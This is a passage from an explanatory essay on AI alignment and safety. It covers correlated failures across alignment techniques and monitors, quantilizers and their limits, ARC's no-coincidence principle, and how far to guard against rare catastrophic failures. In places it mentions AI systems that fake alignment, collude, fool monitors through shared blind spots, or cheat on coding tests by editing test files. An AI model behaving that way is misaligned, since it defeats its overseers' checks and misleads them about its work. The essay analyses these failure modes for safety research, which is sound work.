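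Even a little correlation between failures can remove most of the benefit of combining techniques. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a condition that defeats all ten techniques, and they otherwise fail independently. The chance that all ten fail is then about 1 percent, which is 100 million times what it would be if all failures were independent. An eleventh technique would hardly help unless it worked under that condition.

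Dung and Mai looked for such conditions by comparing seven alignment techniques with seven ways in which techniques might fail. These *failure modes* include a sudden jump in AI capabilities, a model that pretends to be aligned from early in training, AI systems that collude with one another, and a technique that costs so much that developers may not use it. This table counts the entries in their comparison.

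| Technique | Failure modes that apply | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | 5 | 0 |
| Training on AI feedback | 6 | 0 |
| Using a weaker model to train a stronger one | 6 | 0 |
| Debate between AI systems before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Finding and changing a network's internal representations | 2 | 0 |
| Building a stronger system from human-guided subtasks | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | 1 | 2 |

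The first three techniques are the easiest to add to current training methods, but they share five failure modes, so using all three gives much less protection than it seems to. Debate and changing internal representations complement each other better because they share only one failure mode, which is that a model may behave well in training and then generalise dangerously. Six of the seven techniques have this weakness.

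Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Their comparison shows whether a failure mode applies to a technique, but not how likely it is or how often two techniques would fail at once. Some entries are also debatable. For example, Dung and Mai list the technique based on subtasks as protected against deception and collusion, but they also say that the AI systems working on the subtasks may be prone to both. The comparison is more useful for choosing which combinations of techniques to study than for calculating a risk.

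Search can also make failures more correlated than they were at the start. Suppose three monitors each independently miss 10 percent of ordinary bad models, but 1 percent of bad models have a trait that fools all three. Of the bad models that pass all three monitors, 91 percent have the trait. A fourth monitor with the same blind spot would catch only about 8 percent of the remaining bad models, although it catches 90 percent of ordinary ones. A developer who estimated the monitors' independence from unselected models would have no warning of this.

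### Limiting the search with a quantilizer

Designers who cannot remove a search can sometimes limit how strongly it favours any one outcome. Taylor's quantilizer does this by choosing at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a trusted base distribution. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a short proof of the quantilizer's guarantee, along with other results from Taylor's work.

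Write D(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution, Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer, and h(a) for the harm it causes, which is never negative. The quantilizer drops the low-scoring actions and multiplies the probability of each remaining one by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

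expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under D.

The guarantee holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Taylor also proved that no other method gets a better guaranteed result from the same information. If a method made some action more than 1/q times as likely, all the harm might come from that action, and the guarantee would fail. A quantilizer does the best it can within this limit by raising the highest-scoring actions to 1/q times their original probability until it has used up all the available probability.

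*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains an example we can use to try this out. A model gives a good answer 49 percent of the time, a mediocre one 49 percent and a poor one 2 percent. The answers' true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed scorer gives them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so it ranks the poor answer first. The table applies quantilizers to these numbers.

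| Fraction q | Chance of the poor answer | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.40 |

Mild selection helps because it mostly removes mediocre answers, but stricter selection does harm because the poor answer takes up more of the top fraction. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* finds the same pattern for best-of-n in a model with five possible outputs. As the number of draws grows, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10. A designer would need some idea of how common the poor answers are to know where to stop.

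Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, with n in place of 1/q, but a quantilizer gets better scores for the same limit. With a limit of ten, the quantilizer's choice averages the 95th percentile of the original answers, while the best of ten averages about the 91st.

The proof requires that harm is never negative, which rules out large benefits that the score leaves out. Suppose half of all actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half do hidden harm of 100. The average hidden effect is zero, so the base distribution looks harmless. But if the harmful actions also score higher, a quantilizer that takes the top half chooses only harmful actions. Carey shows that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the base distribution keeps a guarantee. *When to use quantilization* argues that we should assume such effects for fully general, autonomous tasks,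 because ordinary actions can have enormous effects in both directions.

Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee quickly. If a system chooses from the top tenth at each of 20 steps, a particular sequence of actions can become 10^20 times as likely as it was before selection. Quantilizing over complete plans would keep the factor at ten, but the designer would then need a trusted distribution over those plans.

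Such a distribution may be hard to get. Developers would probably train a model to imitate trusted people, and the imitation can differ from those people in the places where it matters. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They looked at the KL penalty, which penalizes departures from a model's original behaviour and which they describe as closely related to quantilization.

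A careful imitator is uncertain about what people would do in a new situation, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take. If it gives such an action one chance in 1,000, and the action is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 could still take it every time and stay within its limit. Cohen and colleagues proved a similar result for the KL penalty and an idealised imitator. More training data helps only extremely slowly, because simple situations that nobody has demonstrated keep turning up. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model under such a penalty and found signs of the problem, with results that were bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, although nobody can yet build the ideal version.

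Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, moving a one-legged robot, and playing pinball. In each, the score rewarded the wrong thing. On all three tasks, the quantilizers did better than systems that simply maximised the score. Compared with plain imitation, they did clearly better only with the robot, and somewhat worse on the other two. The guarantee covered only pinball. It limits harm under its assumptions, but it does not ensure that a quantilizer will improve on the people it learns from.

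### When a coincidence needs an explanation

A quantilizer that keeps one action in 1,000 applies about ten *bits of selection*, since halving the possibilities ten times leaves about one in 1,000. Counting bits helps us decide whether a search is enough to explain a surprising result. If a result has a chance of 2^−n and fewer than n bits of selection went into finding it, luck and selection together are unlikely to account for it, so we should look for another reason.

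Searching the FBI's database of 470 million fingerprints supplied almost 29 bits of selection. In the illustration of that case, the assumed resemblance was one in 100 million, a coincidence of fewer than 27 bits, so the search was enough to explain the match. But a DNA profile shared by one person in ten billion is a 33-bit coincidence, and searching a database of 300,000 people supplies only about 18 bits. A match there needs another explanation, most obviously that the person or a close relative left the stain.

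Mathematicians reason in a similar way. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* discusses Timothy Gowers's principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, most mathematicians believe that each digit appears equally often in π, though nobody has proved it. If 3 made up 11 percent of the digits instead of 10, they would expect to find some explanation, even if nobody could turn it into a proof.

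The Alignment Research Center has tried to state the principle precisely for *reversible circuits*. A reversible circuit turns each string of bits into a string of the same length, and no two inputs give the same output, so the input can always be recovered from the output. A circuit that works on 60 bits has 2^40 inputs, or about a trillion, whose last 20 bits are all zero. If the circuit behaves randomly, each of these inputs has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so we would expect about a million such outputs. The chance of getting none is about e^(−1,000,000).

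Some circuits never turn an input ending in a set number of zeros into an output that ends in them too. The reason can be obvious, as with a circuit that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones. The center conjectures that every circuit with this property has some structure that explains it. More exactly, there should be a fast program that reads a circuit and a fairly short hint, and that accepts every circuit with the property when given some suitable hint, but rejects 99 percent of random circuits whatever the hint.

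The coincidence has to be this extreme because someone could search through the circuits. It amounts to about 1.5 million bits. By a rough count, 230,000 bits are enough to specify any circuit of the size the center has in mind, so even choosing the best of all of them would account for only about 230,000 bits of the coincidence. A circuit with the property must therefore have it for some reason other than chance and selection.

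The center wants to use such explanations to estimate the risk of rare failures in neural networks. It acknowledges that the conjecture may be false and that other researchers disagree about the underlying intuition. If the conjecture is false, the center might stop believing that neural networks can be explained in this sense.

Even if the principle is true, knowing that a result has a reason does not tell us whether the reason is good. When a trained program passes 40 yes-or-no tests, the result is no coincidence, but the reason could be an honest solution or an edited test file. The principle is more useful as a reminder that when a safety claim assumes failure would require many errors at once, we should look for a single cause that could produce them all.

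### How far to guard against the worst case

These methods could encourage people to treat every rare danger as if someone were looking for it, which would often be a mistake even when someone is. Suppose fraud costs a card company 10 cents for every $100 of purchases. A new check would halve the fraud, saving 5 cents, but would wrongly refuse one honest customer in 200. If each lost $100 sale costs the company $2 in fees, the check costs 1 cent and is worth having. A stricter check would halve the remaining fraud, saving another 2.5 cents, but would turn away one more customer in 50, at a cost of 4 cents, so the company does better to accept the remaining fraud.

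Thieves search for weaknesses in card payments. The company can still rely on averages because its fraud rate is based on thefts by real thieves, so it already includes the effect of their search. Each theft is also small, the company finds out about most of them, and it can change its checks if the rate rises. An argument about the average is much weaker if a single failure would be irreversible or go unnoticed.

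Quintin Pope, one of the two critics of counting arguments about AI scheming, argued in 2023 that computer security is a poor model for AI alignment. Security is hard because intelligent opponents look for holes, and by default there is no such opponent when a developer trains a neural network. On this view, people who apply the security mindset to alignment expect far too many of their methods to fail.

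Pope is right that a possible failure is not necessarily a likely one. In the poisoning experiments, ordinary training passed close to bad networks without ending up at any of them, and years of work on ImageNet inflated its scores very little. But a failure can be likely even without an opponent, as when models trained with reinforcement learning learned to cheat on tests though nobody wanted them to. Whether a failure is likely depends on whether the training process rewards it. Training often rewards cheating on a coding test, but for many stranger failures, nobody has given a reason why it would.

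In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues for a stricter standard, under which the evidence for a safety claim should become stronger as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse. He argues that average performance reveals little about systems whose rare failures could be catastrophic, and that even risks that seem negligible should be dismissed only with a justification. He cites commercial aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but he does not propose that number for AI, because researchers lack the failure records that would give it meaning.

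That principle would rightly treat card fraud and the loss of control over an AI system very differently. It is harder to apply when developers have to choose among many unlikely dangers, since investigating one takes time from the others. Current research seems to fall short of Navaie's standard. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, he found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results and none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is small, and he coded it alone.

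Guarding against everything can also make a system less safe if the safeguards cost too much for people to use them. In Dung and Mai's comparison, the Scientist AI has the fewest failure modes, but its main one is that developers may not be willing to pay for it. The experiments on self-improving agents showed a similar trade-off between protection and performance. Companies under competitive pressure might choose a weaker method they can afford, or none.

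Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, defended a form of worst-case reasoning in 2021 that avoids some of these drawbacks. He described looking for new alignment methods by proposing one and then trying to tell a plausible, concrete story in which it produces a badly misaligned system. If he can, he changes or drops the method, even if he thinks the story will probably not come true. He wants to find a method for which nobody can tell such a story.

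This approach is useful for research because rejecting an idea on paper takes little effort and doesn't require waiting for a dangerous system to test it on. Researchers also don't need to agree on how likely each story is, which helps because their estimates differ widely. But the approach may discard methods that would have worked, and it may leave none that pass. A company deciding whether to release a system next month has to choose among existing methods, and for that it needs probabilities.

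A story about how a method fails deserves attention if it explains why training would lead to the failure, for example because the failure scores well or because one simple flaw would cause all the errors. Someone who wants to dismiss such a story as bad luck should have to estimate its probability under training. A researcher who also took seriously stories in which a thousand unrelated errors happen to coincide would never finish, because any method fails in a story like that.
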